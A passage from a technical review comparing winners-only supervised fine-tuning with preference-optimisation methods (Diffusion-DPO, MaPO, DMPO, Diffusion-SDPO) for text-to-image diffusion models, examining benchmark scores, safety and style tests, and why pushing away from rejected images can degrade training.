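Every comparison includes MaPO, so none tests SFT_Chosen directly against unmodified SDXL or Diffusion-DPO. Without the SDXL comparison, we can't tell whether training on winners made the model safer, less safe or neither. The five-point difference between SFT_Chosen's and Diffusion-DPO's results against MaPO is at best an indirect guide to how the two compare.

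The win rates also don't measure how often any model makes an unsafe image. Suppose the judge always picked the safe image when only one was safe, and otherwise picked at random. MaPO's win rate minus its loss rate would then equal SFT_Chosen's rate of unsafe images minus MaPO's. A 92% win rate would imply a difference of 84 percentage points, so SFT_Chosen would have to make an unsafe image for at least 84% of the prompts.

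A gap that large is possible, but something else, such as degrees of safety or the quality of the picture, probably also affected the judge's choices. The judge was told to choose the image that better followed the prompt and was safer for general viewing. These aims conflict when the prompt asks for nudity, and their effects can't be separated in the paper's results. GPT-4o was the only judge, so any bias it has towards a certain kind of picture would affect both results.

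### The rebuilt test

The 92% and 87% figures don't appear in the 2026 version of the paper, for which Hong and colleagues rebuilt Pick-Safety. The two versions differ enough to be separate experiments.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sampled | 1,000 | 20,000, before filtering |
| Images made by | SDXL | FLUX.1-Schnell |
| Test prompts | I2P, chosen to elicit unsafe images | HPD v2.1, a general test set |
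| Judges | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct |
| Judgement | Choice between two images | Score on a 10-point scale |

The new test avoids some of the old problems by scoring each model separately, including unmodified SDXL as a starting point and using a second judge. As Hong and colleagues increased the amount of training data, MaPO's safety score kept rising while SFT_Chosen's gradually fell. They plot the scores without giving the values in the text, so the size of the fall is hard to state precisely.

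The fall is more serious than the 2024 result because it suggests that training on safe images can make a model less safe. Hong and colleagues say the fall is expected, since the unsafe images are all among the losers. That would explain why the score didn't improve, but not why it got worse.

The change of generator may help explain this result. FLUX.1-Schnell's images aren't ordinary SDXL outputs, so their average gradient shouldn't be close to zero. If the safe and unsafe images share a look that SDXL lacks, learning that look from the winners could make the unsafe images more likely too. Or training may have damaged the model in some other way that lowered its scores. The loss on the unsafe images would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

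The 2026 paper also says that preparing safe images for supervised training isn't feasible. Yet the winners in Pick-Safety are already meant to be safe, and the 2024 set lacked unsafe prompts to pair with them. A team could pair requests for nudity with pictures of clothed people and train on these pairs with the ordinary denoising loss. The winners would then differ from what the model usually makes for such prompts, so the gradient would no longer be close to zero, and unsafe images would have to become less likely for the same prompts. Neither version of the paper tests this.

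## Does SFT_Chosen make better images than preference objectives do?

The answer depends on the base model. Diffusion-DPO scores higher than SFT_Chosen on SDXL, SFT_Chosen scores higher on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the two are almost equal on Stable Diffusion 2.1. These rankings come from scoring models, because none of the papers behind them includes a human comparison of SFT_Chosen's images with Diffusion-DPO's.

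### SDXL on the full dataset

Hong and colleagues trained SDXL on about a million pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and generated images for 500 prompts from its test set. In the 2026 version of the paper, they revised some scores and added two newer preference objectives, InPO and SmPO.

| Training | Aesthetic | HPS v2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SDXL) | 6.03 | 30.0 | 22.4 |
| SFT_Chosen | 5.95 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
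| Diffusion-DPO | 6.03 | 31.1 | 22.7 (2026: 22.9) |
| MaPO | 6.17 (2026: 6.34) | 31.2 | 22.5 (2026: 22.9) |
| InPO (2026 only) | 6.14 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| SmPO (2026 only) | 6.18 | 30.8 | 23.0 |

SFT_Chosen ranks last in every column and is the only method that lowered SDXL's scores. By these scores, fine-tuning SDXL on only the preferred images was worse than not fine-tuning it.

MaPO's loss adds only a margin term to SFT_Chosen's, so its 1.6-point lead over SFT_Chosen on HPS v2.1 is fairly direct evidence that comparing preferred images with rejected ones helped.

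The PickScore gaps look small because the scale is compressed. PickScore is trained to treat the difference between two scores as a Bradley-Terry reward gap, so a lead of 0.4 means roughly a 60% chance that a user prefers the higher-scoring image.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 reverses the order

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* includes a supervised baseline for both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers trained this baseline themselves but used released checkpoints for Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO and MaPO. Their own method, DMPO, reverses the KL divergence. The scores below are for Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts, with PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIP multiplied by 100.

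| Base model and training | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, none | 20.66 | 26.12 | 32.54 | 5.32 | -0.15 |
| SD 1.5, winners only | 21.24 | 27.01 | 34.31 | 5.52 | 0.50 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 21.06 | 26.42 | 33.37 | 5.47 | 0.08 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-KTO | 21.20 | 27.01 | 33.83 | 5.58 | 0.53 |
| SD 1.5, DMPO | 21.65 | 27.05 | 34.53 | 5.63 | 0.54 |
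| SDXL, none | 22.03 | 26.61 | 36.09 | 5.99 | 0.51 |
| SDXL, winners only | 22.24 | 26.75 | 36.24 | 5.92 | 0.58 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 22.56 | 27.09 | 37.22 | 5.99 | 0.76 |
| SDXL, MaPO | 22.13 | 26.82 | 36.15 | 6.12 | 0.62 |
| SDXL, DMPO | 22.64 | 27.30 | 37.41 | 5.94 | 0.86 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SFT_Chosen beats Diffusion-DPO on all five measures for each of three prompt sets, including the HPS v2 test set and PartiPrompts. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO is better in all 15 comparisons.

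A biased scorer is unlikely to explain the Stable Diffusion 1.5 result. PickScore rates the supervised model higher than Diffusion-DPO, even though it shares Diffusion-DPO's formula and might be expected to favour it. HPS v2 and ImageReward, which were trained on other data, also rate the supervised model higher. When Peng and colleagues independently trained the same base model on preferred images only, PickScore rose by 0.53 and ImageReward by 0.60, close to the 0.58 and 0.64 here.

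Other preference objectives did better than Diffusion-DPO on this base model. Diffusion-KTO beats the supervised model in 10 of the 15 comparisons, mostly by tiny margins, and ties in one. DSPO, a preference objective derived from score matching, wins 7 and loses 8, while DMPO wins 14. Like Diffusion-DPO, DMPO trains on preference pairs and uses a reference model, so Diffusion-DPO may have done worse than the supervised model because of its particular loss function, not because it trains on rejected images. But the researchers picked DMPO's best checkpoint for evaluation, which gives their method some advantage.

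### Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the two-caption method

Saeidi and colleagues compared SFT_Chosen with preference objectives on Stable Diffusion 2.1 while testing their own method, Dual Caption Preference Optimization (DCPO). Both images in a preference pair share one prompt. In their sample of Pick-a-Pic v2, the prompt's CLIP score averaged 26.74 with the preferred images and 25.41 with the rejected ones. They argue that this gap is too small for the model to tell the two groups apart, and that a prompt that fits the rejected image poorly also makes that image's noise harder to predict.

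DCPO gives each image its own caption. An image-captioning model called LLaVA looks at the picture and the original prompt and writes one sentence, which widens the gap in CLIP score from 1.3 to 4.3. Training then uses the Diffusion-DPO loss, with the winner's caption $z^w$ in the winner's errors and the loser's caption $z^l$ in the loser's. Using $E_\theta(x, z)$ for the denoising error on image $x$ with caption $z$, the loss is

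$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(-\kappa\,\big[\,E_\theta(x^w, z^w) - E_{\text{ref}}(x^w, z^w) - E_\theta(x^l, z^l) + E_{\text{ref}}(x^l, z^l)\,\big]\Big)\right]$$

The best version, DCPO-h, is hard to reconcile with the original argument, because a second language model paraphrases the losing image's caption so that it fits the image less closely again.

Saeidi and colleagues trained on about 17,000 pairs, after removing ties and prompts that were very short or very long. They evaluated on 3,200 prompts for HPS v2.1 and 2,500 for PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP. Their ImageReward scores are on a different scale from those above.

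| Training | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | CLIP | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD 2.1) | 20.30 | 25.17 | 55.8 | 26.84 | 0.478 |
| SFT_Chosen | 20.35 | 25.09 | 56.4 | 26.98 | 0.480 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.36 | 25.10 | 56.4 | 26.98 | 0.486 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 20.41 | 24.80 | 55.5 | 26.95 | 0.501 |
| MaPO | 19.41 | 24.47 | 50.4 | 24.82 | 0.411 |
| DCPO, separate captions | 20.46 | 25.10 | 56.5 | 27.00 | 0.497 |
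| DCPO-h | 20.57 | 25.62 | 58.2 | 27.13 | 0.510 |

SFT_Chosen and Diffusion-DPO are nearly tied, but this is weak evidence of which loss is better because training barely changed either model. SFT_Chosen raised PickScore by 0.05 and Diffusion-DPO by 0.06, about a tenth of the gain from similar training on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training set was also about a fiftieth of the size of the full dataset.

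Some differences between the models are larger on individual GenEval tasks than in the total scores. SFT_Chosen drew both objects correctly for 42% of two-object prompts, compared with 48% for Diffusion-DPO and 52% for the base model. But SFT_Chosen did slightly better than Diffusion-DPO at placing objects and giving each one the right attributes.

DCPO-h beats SFT_Chosen on every measure, but it changes several things at once. Saeidi and colleagues also trained Diffusion-DPO with LLaVA's captions for the winners in place of the original prompts. GenEval rose from 0.486 to 0.496, so better captions account for about two-fifths of DCPO-h's lead over ordinary Diffusion-DPO on that measure. On PickScore, they account for about a fifth. SFT_Chosen could use the same captions, and Emu's team credited new captions with improving their model's prompt following, but Saeidi and colleagues don't report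 training SFT_Chosen this way.

### How good the winners are compared with the base model

SFT_Chosen should help only if the winners are better than what the model already makes. Suppose a dataset's generators make bad images 60% of the time. With perfect labels, a winner is bad only when both images in the pair are bad, which happens $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the time. Training on these winners moves the model toward that 36% rate, which improves a base model that makes bad images 50% of the time but harms one that makes them 20% of the time.

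Labeling mistakes raise the break-even point. If people choose correctly in 90% of mixed pairs, 40.8% of winners are bad. At 70% accuracy, 50.4% of winners are bad, so SFT_Chosen would not improve even the weaker base model.

Hong and colleagues give a similar explanation, that SFT_Chosen's results depend on the quality of the training set. They cite Wallace and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning can degrade a strong model such as SDXL.

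The SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores provide a test of this explanation. If it is right, SFT_Chosen should bring the two models' scores closer together, because both learn from the same winners. Diffusion-DPO should leave the gap roughly unchanged, because it improves on whatever the reference model already makes. The table shows SDXL's lead over Stable Diffusion 1.5, calculated from the scores in *Divergence Minimization*.

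| Measure | Lead before training | After training on winners | After Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| HPS v2 | 0.49 | -0.26 | 0.67 |
| CLIP | 3.55 | 1.93 | 3.85 |
| Aesthetic | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| ImageReward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Training on only the preferred images narrowed the gap between SDXL and the older model on every measure. It almost closed the gap on ImageReward, and the older model overtook SDXL on HPS v2. Diffusion-DPO widened the gap on every measure except the aesthetic score. On the other two prompt sets, training on preferred images also removed most of SDXL's ImageReward lead, while Diffusion-DPO slightly increased it.

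Supervised fine-tuning raised PickScore by 0.58 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but by only 0.21 on SDXL, the stronger model. Diffusion-DPO raised it by 0.40 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 0.53 on SDXL, so the smaller supervised gain on SDXL doesn't mean that strong models are harder to improve by any method.

Winning images can also be better than the base model's images in one respect and worse in another. Training on them raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's aesthetic score from 5.32 to 5.52 and lowered SDXL's from 5.99 to 5.92. This would be expected if the winners' average score lies between those of the two models. Hong and colleagues found a similar fall on SDXL, from 6.03 to 5.95.

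The sharpest test would use a base model that is clearly better than the dataset. *Divergence Minimization* applied Diffusion-DPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose scores before fine-tuning are mostly higher than SDXL's. Fourteen of its 15 scores rose, including PickScore on Pick-a-Pic prompts, which went from 22.23 to 22.81. This fits the idea that a preference objective can improve a strong model using pairs from weaker ones. The paper did not test supervised training on this model, although the explanation predicts it would do the most harm in this case.

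A more direct check is to score the winners and compare them with the base model's images for the same prompts. The figures from Saeidi and colleagues allow a rough comparison of prompt matching. The winners' average CLIP score was 26.74, and Stable Diffusion 2.1's images scored 26.84 on the test prompts. On that measure, the model had little to learn from the winners, and SFT_Chosen gained only 0.14. However, the training and test prompts were different, so a small gap between the two averages may mean nothing.

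### What base-model strength doesn't explain

Published results conflict on whether training on winners harms SDXL. Hong and colleagues saw PickScore fall by 0.4, and Peng and colleagues saw ImageReward fall by 0.20, but *Divergence Minimization* reports gains of 0.21 in PickScore and 0.07 in ImageReward. All three studies used the same base model and Pick-a-Pic data, so the strength of SDXL relative to the winners can't explain why scores rose in one and fell in the others. Learning rate, length of training and sampling settings are more likely causes.

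The papers' results also differ on whether MaPO ranks above SFT_Chosen on PickScore. MaPO leads by 0.5 in its own 2024 paper and by 0.9 in the 2026 version. In *Divergence Minimization*, the released MaPO checkpoint trails SFT_Chosen by 0.11, although it leads on 12 of the 15 comparisons. Diffusion-DPO's lead over SFT_Chosen on SDXL is more secure because it appears in both papers on every measure they report.

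Stable Diffusion 2.1 doesn't quite fit the pattern either. Pick-a-Pic's users usually preferred Dreamlike's images to this model's, so SFT_Chosen should have improved it. The model may have gained so little because the training set was small.

In the 2026 MaPO paper, Hong and colleagues built a dataset called Pick-Culture, in which the winners show East Asian people and features. FLUX.1-Schnell, a newer model than SDXL, generated the images. Two vision-language models scored the fine-tuned models for cultural representation. SFT_Chosen did not improve SDXL's scores as the training set grew, but Diffusion-DPO did, and its scores stayed close to MaPO's. SFT_Chosen's failure is also hard to explain, because if the winners reliably had the desired features, imitating them should have helped, however good SDXL was to begin with.

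### Pick-Style: teaching a new look

Pick-Style tests whether a model can learn a style that people want but the prompt doesn't mention. Hong and colleagues built its 1,000 pairs the same way as the 2024 version of Pick-Safety. For each pair, they took a description without style terms and had SDXL generate the winner with "Disney style animated image." in front of it and the loser with "Realistic 8k image." in front. A second set uses pixel art instead of cartoons.

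They trained SDXL on each set with SFT_Chosen, Diffusion-DPO and MaPO, and generated images for 100 new prompts. GPT-4o chose the image that better followed the prompt and looked more like the target style. It chose MaPO's images over SFT_Chosen's and over Diffusion-DPO's more than 73% of the time for cartoons, and almost every time for pixel art. MaPO also beat unmodified SDXL with the style written into the prompt, in 66% of cases for one style and 83% for the other.

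Hong and colleagues say that SFT_Chosen did better than Diffusion-DPO on cartoons. The evidence is indirect, because their chart compares each method only with MaPO, and SFT_Chosen lost to MaPO less often than Diffusion-DPO did. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 75% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a modest difference between two such rates could be chance. The ranking is consistent with the reference-mismatch argument, since SFT_Chosen has no reference model to keep its images close to photographs.

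The training target is a weaker explanation for why SFT_Chosen did worse than MaPO. Every preferred image here is a cartoon, so a model that fully imitated them would always draw cartoons, about as well as SDXL does when the prompt asks for them. Yet Hong and colleagues report that SFT_Chosen failed to learn the style from 1,000 pairs, which suggests that training stopped far short of the target.

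Their settings make this plausible. The default learning rate was $10^{-7}$, and AdamW, the optimiser they used, rescales gradients so that a weight rarely moves by much more than the learning rate in one step. With the warm-up and decay in their schedule, 2,000 steps could move a weight by only about $10^{-4}$, and only if its gradients kept the same sign. *Divergence Minimization* used a learning rate 100 times higher for its own method.

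MaPO may make better use of such a small budget. Its pseudocode adds the same noise to the winner and the loser, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels some of the randomness and much of the shared content. The remaining gradient points more consistently from photograph to cartoon. However, Diffusion-DPO also subtracts the loser's gradient and did no better than SFT_Chosen, so the subtraction can't fully explain MaPO's success.

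Pick-Style therefore supports the claim that losing images can help a model learn faster, but it is weak evidence that SFT_Chosen can't learn a style at all. Hong and colleagues themselves note that DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a particular subject from a few photos, relies mainly on the supervised loss.

In 2026, they replaced the cartoon set with Pick-Cartoon, which uses images from FLUX.1-Schnell, and trained on up to 5,000 pairs. MaPO again beat the other two methods, by a wider margin than in their tests of cultural representation and safety.

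### How far the scores can be trusted

The score tables have no error bars and don't show how much results vary between training runs. For illustration, if the difference between two models' PickScores had an assumed standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 0.09 over 500 prompts and 0.04 over 2,500. On that assumption, the 0.4 drop on SDXL is a real difference between the two sets of weights, while the 0.01 difference between SFT_Chosen and Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 2.1 is within the margin of error. Retraining with a different random seed could still change either result.

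Diffusion-DPO's PickScore on SDXL rose from 22.7 to 22.9 between the two versions of the MaPO paper, although the method had not changed. The reason may be that the 2026 comparison uses official checkpoints. SFT_Chosen's three scores stayed the same.

Tuning probably matters more than chance. In all of these papers, the people who ran SFT_Chosen were proposing a competing method and had more reason to tune their own. Hong and colleagues chose MaPO's learning rate and margin weight after trying several values, but report no similar search for SFT_Chosen. Saeidi and colleagues took the baselines' settings from the original papers but tried several values of $\beta$ for DCPO-h. Between $\beta = 500$ and $\beta = 5000$, DCPO-h's PickScore ranged from 20.43 to 20.57 and its HPS v2.1 score from 25.62 to 26.42. Those ranges are far wider than the gaps between SFT_Chosen and Diffusion-DPO in the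 same table.

MaPO led on SDXL, but on Stable Diffusion 2.1 it scored well below the untrained model on every average score. The Stable Diffusion 2.1 run used MaPO's published settings, which came from a different base model and a much larger dataset, so unsuitable settings are a likelier explanation than a flaw in the loss. Unsuitable settings could also lower SFT_Chosen's scores without anyone noticing, because readers expect a simple baseline to do badly.

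Sampling settings may also put SFT_Chosen at a disadvantage. Pick-a-Pic's generators used classifier-free guidance, so it learns to imitate images that guidance has already sharpened. Applying the usual amount of guidance when sampling from it could overdo the effect. *Divergence Minimization* used a guidance scale of 7.5 for every model, which makes the comparison uniform but may not suit each model equally well.

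There is little human evidence. The same researchers asked people to compare images for 100 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and report that DMPO beat all the baselines, including the supervised model, on overall preference, looks and prompt matching. This is some evidence that a preference objective can beat training only on preferred images, even where SFT_Chosen does best.

Hong and colleagues also entered MaPO, but not SFT_Chosen, in Imgsys, a public arena where anonymous users choose between images from different models. After about 4,000 votes, MaPO ranked 7th of 25, unmodified SDXL 18th and Diffusion-DPO 20th. The two-place gap between SDXL and Diffusion-DPO could easily be chance, but Diffusion-DPO's position is still a reason for caution about the tables above, where the scoring models rated it clearly above SDXL.

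## Does pushing away from losers damage the winners?

Pushing away from losers can damage the winners because the Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on how much more the model improves on the winner than on the loser. That difference also grows when the model gets worse at denoising both images, as long as it worsens more on the loser. This is the main objection to preference objectives, and SFT_Chosen avoids the problem by leaving the loser out.

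### How the winner's loss can rise

In the earlier one-step example, the winner's and loser's gradients had the same length, and subtracting the loser's gradient only made the winner's loss fall by less. Suppose the winner's gradient is still $(1, 0)$ and the learning rate still 0.1, but the loser's gradient is twice as long, at $(1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting it gives $(-0.2, -1.6)$, so the step changes the weights by $(0.02, 0.16)$. The loser's loss rises by $1.2 \times 0.02 + 1.6 \times 0.16 = 0.28$, and the winner's loss rises by 0.02. The winner's lead grows by 0.26, but the model denoises both images less well than before.

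A trainer can prevent this by multiplying the loser's gradient by a factor $\lambda$ before subtracting it. To first order, the two losses then change by

$$\Delta L_w \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta L_l \approx -\eta\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lambda\,\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the winner's loss doesn't rise as long as $\lambda$ is at most $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 / (g_w \cdot g_l)$, which is $1/1.2$, or about 0.83, here. The loser's loss rises only if $\lambda$ exceeds $g_w \cdot g_l / \lVert g_l\rVert^2$, which is 0.3.

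| Factor $\lambda$ on the loser's gradient | Winner's loss | Loser's loss | Growth in the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT_Chosen) | -0.100 | -0.120 | -0.020 |
| 0.083 | -0.090 | -0.087 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | -0.064 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | -0.040 | +0.080 | 0.120 |
| 0.83 | 0 | +0.213 | 0.213 |
| 1 (full subtraction) | +0.020 | +0.280 | 0.260 |

Between 0.3 and 0.83, the step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. Such a range exists for any pair unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Training against losers therefore doesn't have to damage the winners, though it can if the push away from the losers is too strong.

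The problem can also compound, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. Raising the loser's error therefore tends to lengthen its gradient, which lowers the safe limit on $\lambda$. Diffusion-DPO's adaptive weight doesn't correct this, because it shrinks both gradients by the same factor, and MaPO's decaying score has little effect at ordinary error levels.

### What happens during training

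Diffusion-SDPO (Fu et al., November 2025) tracked the losses on winners and losers while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. Each loss was measured relative to the frozen reference model, so a positive value means the trained model denoises the image worse than the base model. Both losses rose while the margin between them kept widening. Over 2,000 steps, the sample images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. The winner's loss also drifted upwards under DMPO, which reverses the KL divergence.

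A rising loss on the winners doesn't prove damage by itself, because some winners are poor images. In the running example, 20.8% of the winners are bad. DPO's ideal optimum at $\beta = 1$ makes good images 1.55 times as likely as before and bad ones 0.17 times as likely. The winners' average log-likelihood then changes by

$$0.792 \ln 1.55 + 0.208 \ln 0.17 \approx -0.02$$

So the winners become slightly less likely on average, even though the share of bad images falls from 40% to 6.9%.

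The artefacts are better evidence of damage, as is a longer training run in which PickScore and HPS v2 rose at first, then levelled off or fell. But the released Diffusion-DPO checkpoint for Stable Diffusion 1.5 still outscores the base model on all five scoring models that Fu and colleagues used. The damage seems to depend on how long and how aggressively a team trains the model.

### How Diffusion-SDPO limits the loser's gradient

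Diffusion-SDPO keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss but calculates a limit on $\lambda$ for each pair. The exact limit requires the gradients for every weight in the network, which are expensive to compare, so the method uses the errors in the predicted noise instead. If $e_w$ is the error on the winner and $e_l$ the error on the loser, the factor is

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\lVert e_w\rVert^2}{e_w \cdot e_l}$$

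The setting $\mu$, between 0 and 1, adds a safety margin. The method caps $\lambda$ at 1 and uses that value when the two errors don't point in a common direction, because the loser's gradient shouldn't hurt the winner in that case.

If this shortcut matched the exact limit, the winner's loss would fall at least $\mu$ times as fast as it does when training on the winner alone. Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which keeps most of the progress SFT_Chosen would make on the winner. In the example above, this setting gives $\lambda = 0.083$, and the loser's loss falls along with the winner's, as it did in their real training run.

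The shortcut seems to work well enough. Using the exact gradients raised PickScore from 21.74 to 21.76, but made each training step take about 70% longer. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed throughout training gave 21.58, compared with 21.31 for ordinary Diffusion-DPO. So simply weakening the loser's gradient brought more than half of the gain, and adjusting it for each pair brought the rest.

However, the guarantee does not account for the curvature of the loss, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and it covers only one pair at a time. A real update averages over 2,048 pairs, and a step that is safe for one pair's winner can still raise the loss on another's.

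Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler remedy in *PrefPI*, which applies Diffusion-DPO to robot control. They also found that the loss could improve because errors on rejected samples rose. They capped how much of that rise counted towards the loss, and penalised any rise past the cap. Together with gradient clipping and averaged weights, this made training much more stable. The cap removes the incentive to keep raising the loser's error, but it doesn't take the winner's error into account.

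### Results on four base models

The table gives scores for three of the models on Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts, with PickScore and HPS v2 multiplied by 100. FLUX.1-dev is a newer model with 12 billion parameters.

| Base model and training | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, none | 20.73 | 26.51 | 5.39 | -0.14 |
| SD 1.5, supervised | 21.28 | 27.65 | 5.69 | 0.58 |
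| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 21.09 | 26.90 | 5.50 | 0.10 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO with the limit | 21.43 | 27.72 | 5.72 | 0.55 |
| SDXL, none | 22.42 | 28.46 | 6.00 | 0.74 |
| SDXL, supervised | 21.83 | 28.09 | 5.79 | 0.60 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 22.51 | 28.68 | 6.01 | 0.84 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO with the limit | 22.57 | 28.76 | 5.98 | 0.88 |
| FLUX.1-dev, none | 22.52 | 28.89 | 6.07 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Diffusion-DPO | 19.98 | 24.67 | 5.29 | -0.78 |
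| FLUX.1-dev, Diffusion-DPO at 1/100 of the learning rate | 22.53 | 28.81 | 6.07 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Diffusion-DPO with the limit | 23.14 | 29.91 | 6.19 | 1.11 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the limit brings Diffusion-DPO up to about the level of supervised training. Across three prompt sets, the limited version wins 9 of 15 comparisons with the supervised model, while ordinary Diffusion-DPO wins only one. This is consistent with the size of $\mu$, which weakens the loser's gradient so much that the update becomes more like that of SFT_Chosen.

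The limit matters less on SDXL, where the limited version beats ordinary Diffusion-DPO in 55% of comparisons, compared with 68% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL, both the limited and ordinary versions score well above the supervised model, which is worse than the base model on every measure. Limiting the loser's gradient can't make up for winners that are no better than the base model's own images, but Fu and colleagues used a lower $\mu$ of 0.6 on SDXL, which keeps more of the comparison between winner and loser in the update.

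The damage is clearest on FLUX.1-dev, where ordinary Diffusion-DPO cut the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.23. At a hundredth of the learning rate, it changed almost nothing. With the limit and the original learning rate, GenEval rose to 0.71. Fu and colleagues conclude that ordinary Diffusion-DPO tends either to destabilise a large model or to leave it unchanged, but they report only those two learning rates, and one in between might have worked.

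The FLUX.1-dev experiment also lacks a supervised baseline. With $\mu$ at 0.99, the update should lower the winner's loss almost as fast as supervised training would. The team trained on 186,000 high-quality pairs and rewrote short or noisy prompts, so training on those winners alone might have produced much of the gain.

The fourth model, Ovis-U1, has 3.6 billion parameters and both generates and edits images. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO raised its HPS v2 score only slightly, from 29.86 to 29.97, while the limited version raised it to 30.82. All of these results come from automatic scores and benchmarks, not human raters.

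### Eight clusters of points

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the failure in a toy experiment with points on a plane, grouped into eight well-separated clusters alternately labelled good and bad. The base model was a three-layer network that had learned to generate all eight. They then trained it with Diffusion-DPO on random pairs, with $\beta$ at 0.5, 1 and 3. As training went on, the samples drifted from the ideal result and became unbalanced or collapsed, to a degree that varied with $\beta$. Training on the good points alone was stable and covered the good clusters well.

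The paper's explanation contradicts itself. Its appendix defines separate losses for good and bad points as negative log-likelihoods, so a lower loss means a higher likelihood. But it then reports that both losses decreased at large $\beta$ and concludes that both kinds of point became less likely.

The set-up suggests that the conclusion is right and the word "decreased" is a slip. The base model had already learned the full mixture of good and bad points, so its average loss over that mixture should have been close to the minimum. That left little room for both losses to fall, though both could easily rise. A rise would also match what Fu and colleagues measured on images.

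The experiment with points on a plane shows that Diffusion-DPO can fail even with clean labels and a very simple task, so noisy preferences aren't needed to explain the failure. But it can't show how often the failure happens in image models, which have far more weights and directions in which to separate winners from losers. It also makes winners-only training look better than it might on real data, because every winner is good and the good clusters are exactly the target, which isn't true of Pick-a-Pic. The collapse of FLUX.1-dev is much stronger evidence about large image models.

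### Can the trained models tell winners from losers?

If Diffusion-DPO learned people's preferences well, its denoising should improve more on the winner than on the loser for new pairs too. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, using 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2's validation set. They counted a pair as correct when the model improved on the reference model's denoising more for the winner than for the loser. The last column shows the average win rate against unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 across five scoring models, on Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

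| Training | Pairs ranked correctly | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO (released model) | 48.3% | 67.1% |
| Diffusion-KTO (released model) | 50.7% | 76.5% |
| Winners only | 50.7% | 76.8% |
| DSPO | 51.3% | 76.9% |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 60.1% | 78.8% |

With 5,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. The middle three results are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and Diffusion-DPO did slightly worse than guessing. Yet all of these models usually made better images than the base model, so much of what they learned must have been features that winners and losers share, rather than differences between them.

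Counting correctly ranked pairs also ignores the size of each gap. A few large gaps could widen the average margin even if the model ranks only half the pairs correctly. The test also covers new pairs, whereas Fu and colleagues tracked the margin during training, so some of the margin they saw may not carry over to new pairs.

The 50.7% for SFT_Chosen means that in about half of the pairs, training on winners improved the model's denoising of the loser at least as much as its denoising of the winner, or harmed it no more. The test doesn't show whether the losers became more or less likely overall, but it gives no sign that SFT_Chosen made them less likely relative to the winners.

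### Moving the reference model

Kang and colleagues attribute the weak results of Diffusion-DPO to its frozen reference model, which they think keeps the trained model from exploring. They replace the reference with a copy of the current model every few dozen steps. Each replacement resets the margin to zero, so pairs whose winner was already well ahead regain their full weight in training.

Without a limit, the repeated pushing ruined the model. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, report that as the margin grew, so did the distance from the original model and the prediction errors. To prevent this, they stop updating the reference model once it has moved too far from the original. They estimate the distance from the difference between the two models' denoising losses on a few winners, so the rule in effect limits how much the error on winners can change.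 They also put more weight on the early steps of generation, when the picture's layout forms, because the model ranked pairs less accurately there.

In the 2025 version's own training runs, moving the reference model raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate from 69.4% to 76.8%, and the changes to the time steps brought it to 78.8%. The distance threshold has to be set carefully, since making it five times as large cut the win rate to 71.5%. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO with five times the learning rate beat the base model only 24.4% of the time.

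Better ranking brought only a modest advantage over SFT_Chosen. In the conference version, the improved Diffusion-DPO model won 55.9% of direct comparisons with SFT_Chosen on Pick-a-Pic prompts. That lead came mostly from PickScore, where its win rate was 71.7%, compared with 49.0% to 55.0% on the other four scoring models. On the two other prompt sets, it won about 60% on average.

Kang and colleagues also say that earlier studies trained their supervised baselines on both winners and losers, while Kang and colleagues trained theirs on winners only. Fu and colleagues describe their baseline only as supervised fine-tuning, so it may not be exactly SFT_Chosen.

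### Stability without suppression

SFT_Chosen has no second gradient to balance against the winner's, so it avoids the kind of collapse that Diffusion-DPO caused in FLUX.1-dev.

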